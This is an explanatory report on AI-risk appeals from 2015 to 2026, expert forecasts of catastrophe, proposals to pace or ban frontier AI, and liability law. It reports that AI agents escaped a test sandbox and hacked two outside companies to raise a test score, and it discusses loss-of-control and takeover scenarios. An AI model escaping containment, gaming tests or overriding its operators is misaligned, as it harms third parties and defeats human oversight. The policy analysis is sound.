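# Calls to regulate AI and hold technology companies accountable, and expert timelines for catastrophic AI risk

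## The appeals, the people behind them and what their dates mean

Since 2023, prominent AI researchers, and later the staff and heads of AI companies, have signed public appeals asking governments to regulate AI and hold the companies that build it accountable for harm. Many signers have also estimated how soon a catastrophe could come, with answers ranging from less than a year to several decades. These estimates are hard to compare because the signers often have different events in mind and mean different things by a date.

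### Frontier AI and the people who warn about it

The appeals concern frontier AI models, which are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and the companies that build them. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines a general-purpose system as one that can perform a wide variety of tasks, from writing text to producing images and code. Because the most capable models keep changing, lawmakers who need a fixed threshold have used computing power as a proxy. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), a law of September 2025, treats a model as a frontier model if its training, including later fine-tuning, took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, according to the archive copy of the statute in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Very few firms can afford training on that scale. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* names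 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as the kind of company the law covers, and Meta and xAI compete with them.

Geoffrey Hinton, of the University of Toronto, spent most of his career improving neural networks, programs that learn from examples and are the basis of today's AI. He left Google in 2023 to speak freely about AI's dangers, and won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 2024. He had shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honor in computer science, with Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio. Bengio, of the Université de Montréal, chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, with advisers from over 30 countries and international organizations. Hinton is one of its senior advisers. The report makes no policy recommendations, so Hinton and Bengio sign appeals as individuals.

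Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback there. The method uses people's ratings of a model's answers to train it toward the answers they prefer, and modern chatbots depend on it. He then led safety work at the US government's main AI agency, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and still advises it. He also runs the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. In September 2026 he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation and its Safety and Security Committee. That committee has the final say on whether OpenAI releases a new model, according to Freedom Bunker's *That's Terrifying* (2026), a reposted news story.

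Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, started out as a biologist and moved into AI in 2014. He recounts in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that he was working on its risks by 2016. He and Christiano both help to govern companies that they want governments to restrain. This lets them see systems that outsiders have not seen, but it also leads critics to question their motives. Amodei acknowledges that his advocacy has drawn accusations of hype and of regulatory capture, meaning rules that suit the leading firms.

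### From a research letter to calls for law

The first of these documents to gather most of the field was an open letter announced on 11 January 2015 by the Future of Life Institute, a think tank (Galef, 2015, *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter*). The letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Future of Life Institute, 2015), asked nothing of governments. It called for research on making AI reliable and useful to society: "our AI systems must do what we want them to do." The signatories included Hinton, Bengio, LeCun, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, and Christiano, then a graduate student at Berkeley. By the time *AI Magazine* printed the letter, it had nearly 7,000 signatures. Its request was general enough to be easy to agree with. The requests became more specific in 2023, when Elon Musk and others asked for a six-month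 pause in AI development, and when Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman backed a statement calling AI risk a global priority. In September 2025, more than 200 scientists and politicians asked for binding international "red lines" (Jackson, 2025, *Over 200 Leaders Demand Binding Global AI Rules Before It’s Too Late*). Another statement that autumn called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at nearly all mental work.

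An incident at OpenAI set off the appeals of 2026. On 21 July the company disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a cybersecurity test (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). A week later, employees of the frontier companies published "Pacing the Frontier," which asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if necessary. It had 1,134 signatories on the first day (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026) and more than 1,200 the day after (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). In September Amodei called for a slowdown himself, and six companies signed a voluntary safety accord with the White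 House. On 13 October about 400 scientists, including Hinton and Bengio, argued that voluntary commitments were not enough and asked for an international body to oversee how developers contain dangerous models. LeCun did not sign. He attributes the recent incidents to engineering failures, according to *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026). In November Christiano gave three public lectures in Toronto on the risk of an AI takeover, Amodei published an outline for legislation, and Hinton was scheduled to brief the European Union's 27 leaders in Dublin.

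### What the word "catastrophe" covers

Broadly defined, a catastrophe is harm on the scale of many deaths or billions of dollars, and several quite different events fit that definition.

Misuse is deliberate harm by people using AI, for example in a cyberattack or in making a biological weapon. The AI may work exactly as its designers intended. Loss of control means any situation in which an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot correct it, whether or not this causes harm. Amodei (2026) concedes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that nobody was hurt in the July incident and that the economic damage was minimal. He worries that equally disobedient but more capable agents could do enormous damage.

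An AI takeover is the most extreme loss of control, in which AI systems pursuing their own goals decide what happens and people can no longer stop them. In the lecture transcript *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), Christiano says that he, a member of his audience or Donald Trump would have as little success trying to stop such systems as a private citizen trying to stop the US military.

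A takeover would not necessarily kill everyone. Christiano thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die during one or soon after, but he would call it a takeover even if everyone survived, because it would end human self-determination. Extinction could also happen without a takeover, for instance if people used AI to design a disease. The term existential catastrophe covers both extinction and a permanent, severe loss of humanity's control over its own future, so a lasting takeover would qualify even if nobody died.

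In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) expect most real cases to combine several of these causes. They also add a category, systemic risk, for harms such as mass unemployment that can arise without any single AI system misbehaving. The distinctions still matter for policy. Safeguards around a model affect whether a stranger can use it to build a weapon, while the risk of its own developer losing control of it depends, as Amodei argues, on how carefully the company trains and inspects it, and on whether anyone can make the company hold it back.

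Size is a separate matter from cause, and here the law supplies an anchor. SB 53 defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will play a material part in harm on either of two scales: more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or property damage and losses above $1 billion. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

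- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

A California Assembly analysis of the bill gives the same thresholds. The weapons clause describes misuse, the last clause describes loss of control, and the middle clause could involve either. The definition excludes lawful federal government activity, harm to which the model did not materially contribute, and information that people could get in much the same form from a source other than this kind of AI model. Because the harm must come from a single incident, a thousand separate frauds of $2 million each would fall outside the definition, even though they total $2 billion. The definition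 determines which risks developers must assess and report.

Researchers often use "catastrophic" to mean something far larger. Grey and Segerie reserve the word for events that affect roughly 10 percent of the world's population and from which humanity can recover, and they call an event existential if it cannot. Ten percent is about 800 million people, or about 16 million times the number in the California law. Because definitions differ this much, a forecast of an "AI catastrophe" with no stated threshold is nearly impossible to interpret.

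### Four claims about time

The date in a warning can also mean several things. Headlines merge at least four.

A date for the arrival of superintelligence is a claim about technology. After interviewing Paul Christiano in November 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel summarized Christiano's view as a one-in-three chance, if nobody slows down, of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces the summary in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026). The chance that things go wrong is a separate estimate, because such a system might exist and never try to overthrow the government.

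Christiano and Amodei both give dates for when AI could become capable of causing a catastrophe. In October 2026 Christiano told reporters there was "a real chance" that within six to 18 months humanity would find it very hard to prevail against AI systems if those systems chose to fight. BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”* has the full remark. Amodei's September essay gives a horizon of six to 12 months. He worries that by then a swarm of misaligned agents could be capable of taking over the entire internet and causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but he puts no probability on their doing it.

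A forecast of how likely something is by a given date needs an event, a probability and a deadline. Without all three, nobody can check it against what happens. For example, La Nouvelle Tribune's *Le « parrain » de l'intelligence artificielle met en garde contre un risque* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Christiano put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 15 percent over three years.

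The 2025 red-lines appeal called for governments to reach an international agreement by the end of 2026, "before the window for meaningful intervention closes." A political deadline like this has to fall well before the feared event, since laws and treaties take time to write and enforce. If the date passes and nothing terrible has happened, that alone does not prove the signers wrong, because they may have been right that later action would be harder.

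The headline of *AI could wipe out humans in the next three years* (2026), on Linda Ikeji's Blog, credits the warning to the "Godfather of AI," Hinton's nickname, but the three-year forecast was Christiano's and concerned an AI takeover. Christiano opened his November 2026 lectures by saying he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years," with meaningful risk even in the next six to 12 months. The following night he gave the shorter horizon as six to 18 months, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026). Hinton then remarked that he had been telling people AI might become smarter than humans within 10 years, whereas Christiano was saying "this stuff might happen in the next 18 months." Hinton's own published figure for extinction, from December 2024, was a 10 to 20 percent chance within thirty years.

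Any estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe assumes something about policy, even if the speaker doesn't state it. Press accounts often quote Christiano as putting the odds of an AI takeover at 50%, but leave out his condition that developers build AI as quickly and easily as they can. He hopes the real figure is much lower, though he still thinks the risk is exceptionally high under realistic policies. He also said that no such estimate, including his own, is based on a quantitative model or a set of comparable past events. Amodei goes further and rejects the idea that AI carries a fixed chance of disaster, because the size of the risk depends on what developers and governments do.

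### Putting different periods on one scale

Ten percent over ten years and 15 percent over three years are hard to compare by eye. Annual risk makes it easier: the chance that an event happens in a given year if it has not happened before. Call it h and suppose that it stays the same every year. The chance of getting through one year without the event is 1 − h, and the chance of getting through n years is (1 − h) multiplied by itself n times. If P is the total risk over the n years, then (1 − h)^n = 1 − P, and solving for h gives

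h = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/n)

For a risk of 10 percent over ten years, P is 0.10 and n is 10. The tenth root of 0.90 is about 0.9895, so h is about 0.0105, or 1.05 percent a year. Dividing 10 percent by ten gives 1 percent a year, which is slightly too low. Ten years at 1 percent add up to only 9.6 percent, because each later year's risk counts only if the event has not already happened. The error is larger for higher risks. A 50 percent risk over three years is 20.6 percent a year, but division gives 16.7 percent. The formula can also convert an annual risk into a risk over several years, so a steady 1.05 percent a year becomes 27 percent over thirty years.

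Christiano's estimate of 15 percent implies a higher annual risk than Hinton's 10 to 20 percent because it covers a shorter period. Christiano's figure comes to about 5.3 percent per year, seven to 15 times as high as Hinton's 0.35 to 0.74 percent. This gap does not show how far the two men disagree, since Hinton was estimating extinction and Christiano a catastrophic loss of control, and Hinton gave his figure almost two years earlier.

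The constant rate is assumed for simplicity. Christiano expects AI to improve much faster once it automates AI research, which would concentrate the risk in particular years. A total risk of 10 percent over ten years is as consistent with nine years of no risk and one year at 10 percent as it is with a constant rate, and a government deciding when to act would want to know which it faced.

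## Appeals to pause, slow or ban the most advanced AI

A government that expected the danger from AI to fall within a few years would want a way to slow development during those years. The signers of public appeals since 2023 disagree about how to get one. Some asked companies to stop immediately, and others asked for a ban on one kind of system until certain conditions are met. The company employees who signed an appeal in July 2026 asked only for tools that would make a later slowdown possible.

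### The letters of 2023

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* is dated 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, then the most capable public model. The signers called on all AI laboratories to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every major developer, with governments imposing a moratorium if the companies did not agree quickly. Laboratories and outside experts were to use the pause to write shared safety rules. The signers also asked lawmakers for new regulators and for liability when AI causes harm.

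Nine days later, the institute narrowed the request in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), saying that research in general and the use of systems already on the market could continue.

Bengio, Musk and the historian Yuval Noah Harari were among the early signers of the letter, which eventually gathered more than 30,000 signatures. No leading company paused in response, and no government ordered one to. Musk launched his own AI company, xAI, that July. The letter did not explain how anyone could check that a laboratory had stopped.

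For *Why They're Worried* (2023), MIT students Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec contacted the letter's first hundred signatories and interviewed those who were willing about why they had signed. Relatively few were mainly afraid that AI would wipe out humanity, although much of the press coverage treated the letter as a warning about extinction. Many were more concerned about how fast Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were racing each other, and many did not believe a six-month pause would happen. The interviewees were a small group of volunteers, and early signers may differ from the thousands who came later. Even so, the interviews are a reason not to treat all 30,000 signatures as predictions of catastrophe.

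The Statement on AI Risk, which the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published on 30 May 2023, said in one sentence that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority," on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio signed it, with more than 300 others. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, none of whom had signed the pause letter, also signed, which put the heads of three leading AI companies on record as taking extinction seriously. The statement proposed no measures, set no deadline and committed nobody to stop anything, so companies gave up little by signing, and nobody can say whether the signers got what they asked for.

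### A deadline and a prohibition

The organizers of the Global Call for AI Red Lines deliberately did not mention extinction because they judged that the word would have kept most of the heads of state and organizations from signing. They wrote instead about losing meaningful human control, which they saw as a step toward most of the worst outcomes, including extinction.

The French Center for AI Safety, The Future Society and Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI launched the call for AI red lines on 22 September 2025. More than 200 people signed it, including former heads of state and Nobel and Turing prize winners, as did more than 50 organizations. The signers use "red line" to mean a use of AI or a behavior by an AI system that every government would forbid. They wanted an international agreement on red lines, with "robust enforcement mechanisms," by the end of 2026, and left governments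 to choose the lines.

As of early December 2026, less than four weeks before the deadline, governments have not reached that agreement. The United States and China have taken a much smaller step. Amodei notes that the White House moved in September to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which can help contain an accident but does not prohibit anything. In October, scientists asked for an international body to oversee dangerous models, which is the enforcement that the red-lines signers had wanted in place by now.

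On 22 October 2025, a month after the red-lines call, the Future of Life Institute published its superintelligence statement. The signers called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. More than 800 people had signed by the launch, including Hinton, Bengio, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. The total later passed 100,000.

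No government has enacted such a ban. A bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go further than the statement by permanently outlawing superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

The two conditions are demanding, and the statement did not specify who would decide whether they had been met. Hinton and LeCun have worked in the same field for decades and still disagree about whether the danger is real, so a conditional ban could easily last indefinitely. Superintelligence does not yet exist, and a regulator would have to apply the ban before it does. That would require a lower threshold that the regulator could measure before or during training, and the signers did not propose one.

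### A request from inside the companies

People who build AI systems wrote "Pacing the Frontier," published on 28 July 2026. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that signers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta included chief executives and chief scientists. By early August the list had grown to 1,324 names. Willison, a programmer with a widely read blog, names Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Ilya Sutskever, formerly of OpenAI and now at Safe Superintelligence, among the signers.

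The signers wanted Washington to back international work on technical methods and governance that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development, in which AI systems increasingly carry out AI research themselves. They argued that society may need "the option to buy time" for security and oversight, and that it doesn't have that option today. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, stresses that they were asking to prepare for coordination, not to change speed now. The signers gave no deadline and did not say what should trigger a slowdown or who should order it.

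Fortune (2026) called the wording careful and slightly vague, and suggested that the signers may have had the regulatory climate in mind. Export controls had recently forced Anthropic to suspend its two most advanced models for several weeks, and officials had made OpenAI delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6. These actions showed that the US government could hold back a finished model, but the signers said nobody yet had the tools to control how fast several companies build the next one.

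### Amodei's three steps

On 12 September Amodei called for a slowdown. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* he gave two reasons: the Hugging Face incident and the speed of progress since the summer. He attributed that speed mainly to AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. "Pacing," as Amodei defines it, means that companies take enough time to align and safeguard their models and that outsiders confirm it. It does not mean halting training. Aligning a model means making its goals and behavior match what its developers intend.

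He still thinks that a pause made little sense in 2023. Models then could not act coherently on their own or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so studying them would have taught researchers little about those dangers. He compares such research to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do show such behavior, and he believes that an extra year or two of research on them could greatly reduce the risk. His objection addresses only part of the 2023 letter, because its signers also wanted time to write safety rules and set up regulators, which did not require a more dangerous model to study. Three years later, "Pacing the Frontier" said that the world still lacked the governance tools for a slowdown.

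Amodei's first step is embedded evaluators, outside experts who work permanently inside each frontier company. He suggests METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. The evaluators would have desks, badges, company computers and access similar to the company's own risk teams, according to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026). They could talk to employees directly and publish without the company's editorial control. Anthropic could remove sensitive information from their reports, but it could not remove a finding for being unflattering. Amodei took the idea from banking, where regulators sometimes station supervisors inside a bank. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for others.

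The second step is for companies in democratic countries to coordinate on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Because passing laws takes time, he wants companies to start voluntarily. He also wants the US government to grant an antitrust waiver, since competition law can prevent rivals from agreeing to hold back their products.

The third step is coordination with authoritarian governments, especially China's. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes four levels of possible agreement, rising from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. One of the higher levels is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, which Amodei compares to the SALT agreements that capped American and Soviet nuclear missiles. He thinks such a limit is barely achievable. Meanwhile, he would keep advanced chips out of China.

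Altman and Musk backed the essay the same weekend. *'We must slow the pace'* (Financial Express, 2026) reports that Altman also promised independent evaluators the same kind of access at OpenAI. The White House accord followed at the end of the month. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Those measures could help show whether a company is being careful, but they do not require it to slow down.

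### A speed limit in law

Amodei's second essay, of 30 November, moved from voluntary steps to legislation. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary, lists the terms of his five principles:

1. **Risk assessment.** A company would have to assess a new frontier model before training it or using it internally, as well as before releasing it. It would also have to disclose serious incidents to the public.
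2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or organizations they license, would test models for biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks. The government could block training and internal use as well as release, following a set procedure.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company would have to admit them. They could be government staff or come from licensed private organizations.
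4. **A speed limit.** A company would have to wait, "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially," before using a significantly more capable model to improve later frontier models. An agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Work on alignment, security and safety would probably be exempt.
5. **Pacing.** An agency would set capability thresholds and the safety requirements that go with them. It would block any model that passed a threshold without meeting the requirements, even if the model posed no imminent danger.

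Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which keeps the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor from running away. How much it would slow a company depends on how quickly each model can help to produce the next. If every new model must wait w days before it can do so, a company can complete at most 365/w generations a year, which is about six with a 60-day wait and four with a 90-day wait. That limit would barely affect a company that needs eight months to build each generation, though the wait could still delay it somewhat. If AI shortened the work to two weeks, the wait would largely determine the company's pace. The rule would not limit how much each generation improves, and a company could keep using its older models for research during the wait.

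Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of the rule, which by the same arithmetic allows 26 generations a year. It also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* adds that no safety incident prompted the delay and that staff used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in the company's internal systems. More than 100 employees are moving to safety work, according to *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models.

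Amodei wants any federal law to set a minimum that states may exceed, and he would leave existing liability law in force. He still rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable." His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes companies can build AI safely. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, points out that only the first reason concerns rivals. He wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included everyone. If Amodei would not, a treaty with China would not settle his disagreement with people who want a ban.

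### Pause, ban or preparation

| Appeal | Who would have to act | What would stop or slow | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | AI companies, or governments if they refused | Training of systems stronger than GPT-4 | At least six months |
| Statement on AI Risk, May 2023 | Nobody in particular | Nothing specified | Not applicable |
| Red Lines call, September 2025 | Governments, by the end of 2026 | Uses and behaviors they agree to forbid | No end date |
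| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Not specified | Development of superintelligence | Until there is scientific consensus on safety and strong public support |
| "Pacing the Frontier," July 2026 | The US government, with other countries | Nothing yet | No date or trigger |
| Amodei's outline, November 2026 | Congress and a federal agency | Use of new models to improve later ones; models that fail safety requirements | 60 to 90 days at first; until the model meets the requirements |

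Amodei's fifth principle is closer to the superintelligence statement than his rejection of a pause suggests. Both would block a system until someone is satisfied that it is safe. Amodei would have an agency make that judgment at several thresholds, starting well below superintelligence, while the statement's signers would leave it to scientists and the public, with superintelligence as the only threshold. An agency can decide much faster than a scientific field can reach consensus, which makes Amodei's version more workable but also easier for companies to influence.

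Whether to slow down now or only to prepare depends partly on whether the tools are missing. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, thinks the US government could require American companies to pace themselves today with almost no preparation. Its *How to pace the US frontier* starts with the simplest option, a mandatory temporary pause on improving frontier models, including those that companies use only internally. The group thinks preparation would reduce the downsides of a slowdown and make it more effective, but is not a precondition. This is compatible with the employees' position if they had in mind an international slowdown that other countries could trust, which is much harder to arrange than an order to a few American companies. If Christiano's horizon of six to 18 months is right, an international effort to design new tools could easily finish too late.

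### Why companies say they cannot slow down alone

The employees wrote that each company and each country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down by itself. Axios describes the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two companies would both rather slow down together than race. Each still does better by racing whatever its rival does, because it takes the lead if the rival slows down and avoids falling behind if the rival races. Both therefore race, though they would prefer that neither did. A binding rule lets them slow down together without having to trust each other.

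Companies have slowed down on their own for short periods. Altman said the Hugging Face breach forced OpenAI to pause its model training. Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026, and Amodei later wrote that this probably lost the company "a significant chunk" of a lead of several months, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a skeptical blog post. These cases support a weaker claim than the employees' wording suggests. A company can slow itself for weeks or months if it accepts losing ground, but this does little to slow the field while competitors keep going.

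Whether rival countries pause or race depends on what each side believes. The New Indian Express describes a model of a two-player race by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. Its four variables are the gap in capability, the size of the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control, and doubt about whether the prize exists. Depending on their values, both sides pause, both race, both would like to pause but fear betrayal, or the leader pauses while the laggard races to catch up. In the model, that last outcome ends when the laggard comes to see a catastrophe as more harmful, and cutting off its chips does not end it. If that is right, sharing evidence about dangerous incidents with Beijing might do more for a mutual slowdown than export controls, to which Amodei devotes more of his essay. However, the result comes from a simplified game, and chip controls could still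 provide more time by keeping the gap wide.

How long the United States could slow down without losing its lead over China is an empirical question. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese companies are six to seven months behind American ones, and that they would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American work closely. Chinese companies train on the outputs of American models, copy methods that American laboratories have already shown to work, and pick up ideas that leak out. An American slowdown would leave them less to copy, so they would slow down somewhat too.

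The newsletter also argues that limits on computing power would set the leader back less than they seem to, because each step up in capability takes several times as much computing as the one before. If each step took ten times as much, for instance, a company that gave up half its computing power would lose only about 0.3 of a step. ChinaTalk expects such limits to shrink the American lead but not eliminate it. These estimates depend on Chinese companies continuing to rely on American work, but they weaken the argument that the United States cannot act until China agrees.

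### How anyone could check a slowdown

A rule against racing helps only if each side can tell whether the other is obeying it. Arms control has worked best where violations were visible from a distance. The New Indian Express notes that the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which other countries could detect, but not underground tests, which were hidden from them. The SALT agreements capped missiles, which satellites could count. From outside, a data center training a more powerful model looks the same as one answering users' questions. Limits on inputs such as computing power are easier to check than limits on the rate of improvement, but Amodei concedes that companies may find ways around input limits.

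This is why he puts embedded evaluators first. With access to training records and staff, they could see whether a company follows its stated practices, down to what he calls the "nuts and bolts." METR began assessing Anthropic's models and safety practices after an agreement in October. In November it reported that the company's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI as they would have without it. A speed limit on recursive self-improvement would need this kind of measurement, which METR could make only with inside access.

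Mowshowitz says the access is narrower than Amodei first promised, because companies also want to protect their trade secrets. He worries that a company could write risk reports that satisfy the law but reveal little.

Anthropic's own delay is a small test of whether outsiders can verify a pause. Tech Trenches objects that no outsider saw the original November start date or will see the day pretraining begins, and that Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough. Tech Trenches does believe that Anthropic postponed something, because the company had already told investors in its October share prospectus that it was delaying a model by more than a month, and a false statement there carries legal risk. The 14-day rule is harder to confirm. It exempts safety research, and Anthropic itself decides what counts as safety research and what counts as work that makes models more capable.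 The same experiment can serve both purposes, so an evaluator would have to judge the research's purpose as well as its timing.

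## Proposals to make AI companies legally answerable

An evaluator inside an AI company can report that the company broke its own safety rule, but if the rule is voluntary, the company has no legal duty to follow it. Several groups of scientists and former politicians have asked governments to impose duties that carry legal consequences. Some of these duties would apply before a company trains or releases a model. Liability, a legal duty to pay for harm one has caused, applies after the harm occurs, though the prospect of paying is meant to make the company more careful from the start.

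### Appeals for binding duties

The 2023 pause letter gave liability one line in a longer list. Seven months later, 24 researchers made it part of a full program in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023; final version in *Science*, May 2024). The paper asked governments to hold frontier developers and owners accountable for harms "that can be reasonably foreseen and prevented," including harm that foreseeably comes from deploying a powerful system whose behavior nobody can predict. A developer could not excuse itself by saying that the model's behavior had surprised it, because it knew this might happen when it released the model.

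They also wanted large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. By their estimate, only 1 to 3 percent of AI publications were about safety. (A share of publications is not a share of spending, so the gap between the two figures is only a rough guide to how much would have to change.)

Their most demanding request was to reverse the burden of proof. Before taking a risky step, a developer would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system's risks will stay within acceptable limits. Makers of aircraft and medical devices already do this. Governments would set the limits, have experts check the argument, and hold the developer liable if its safety claims later proved false. The strictest rules would start automatically when AI reached certain capabilities. People who disagree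 about timelines could therefore support the same law, because the strictest rules would never apply if progress stalled.

TIME's *AI Experts Call For Policy Action to Avoid Extreme Risks* judged that the recommendations were not new and closely matched the policies most popular in a survey of experts that May. Pieter Abbeel, a Berkeley professor who had not signed the earlier letters, signed this one, telling the magazine that its cautious optimism suited him better.

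*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* is a letter of 4 June 2024 from 13 current and former employees of AI companies, 11 of them from OpenAI. Six of the 13 signed anonymously. The signatories described themselves as "among the few people who can hold [the companies] accountable to the public," but said that broad confidentiality agreements kept them silent. According to Computing's *Staff at top AI companies sign letter calling for more transparency*, OpenAI had made departing employees' vested shares depend on a promise not to criticize the company, a policy it says it has reversed.

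The signers asked the companies for four voluntary commitments. A company would not forbid or punish criticism about risk. It would set up an anonymous channel to its board, regulators and an independent organization. It would let staff raise concerns publicly as long as they protected trade secrets, and it would not retaliate against anyone who disclosed confidential information after the other routes had failed. Hinton, Bengio and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell endorsed the letter. A company can withdraw these commitments, which is one reason to put the protections into law.

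That September, Hinton, Bengio and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao met other scientists and policy experts in Venice as part of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings. The participants, who issued IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), thought highly capable AI was likely in the coming decades but could arrive imminently, and they wanted governments to prepare in case it did. According to *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), the organizers' account, national safety authorities would agree on model registration, incident reporting, contingency plans, and "tripwires," or warning signs that set off a response. Developers would need a safety case before deploying any model above a set capability threshold, and independent auditors would check the safety case. The scientists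 also asked for research into how one state could verify another's safety claims.

On 27 March, The Elders, a group of former heads of government and other public figures, issued the declaration *Governments must act now to manage AI for the public good* (2026). Its 16 signatories include Bengio, Russell and the former presidents of Colombia, Mongolia and Ireland. They reject three common arguments against regulation: that the technology moves too quickly, that companies will regulate themselves, and that geopolitical competition matters more than public safety. They ask for accountability but do not mention liability or any other mechanism for achieving it. Most of their examples are harms already under way, such as mass surveillance and the use of commercial AI in weapons.

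In October 2026, after the Hugging Face breach, scientists from 34 countries called for an international body to set containment standards for AI systems capable of cyberattacks and keep a registry of failures. Companies would report every security incident in which containment failed, and the reports would eventually become public, according to BetaKit's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*. CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* adds that developers would at first keep frontier models "air-gapped," meaning physically disconnected from outside networks. The scientists wanted companies to adopt strict containment without waiting for the new body.

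*Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI* reports that they also blamed some of the incidents on "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices." LeCun, who did not sign, gave a similar diagnosis. This diagnosis also makes legal duties easier to justify, since a court or regulator can recognize such a lapse without settling any dispute about superintelligence.

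### What each duty requires, and when

| Mechanism | What the company has to do | When |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Pay if its lack of reasonable care caused the harm | After the harm |
| Strict liability | Pay for the harm even if it took reasonable care | After the harm |
| Product liability | Pay if a defect in its product caused the harm | After the harm |
| Compulsory insurance | Buy cover for claims up to a set amount | Before training or release |
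| Outside audits | Open its models, records and staff to independent experts | During development and after release |
| Incident reporting | Tell an agency about escapes, break-ins and similar failures | Within hours or days of discovery |
| Whistleblower protection | Let staff report dangers without punishing them | At all times |

The first three proposals belong to tort law, the law of civil wrongs. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who previously worked mainly on climate policy, has done the most to apply tort law to catastrophic AI risk. He explains his case at length in a 2024 podcast interview, AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*. In a summary of his research, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, he names the need to prove negligence as one of two main weaknesses of current American law.

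To prove negligence, the injured person generally has to identify a precaution that a reasonable company would have taken but the defendant did not. For frontier AI, nobody knows which precautions are sufficient. A company that did roughly what its rivals did could look careful even if the whole industry was taking a large risk.

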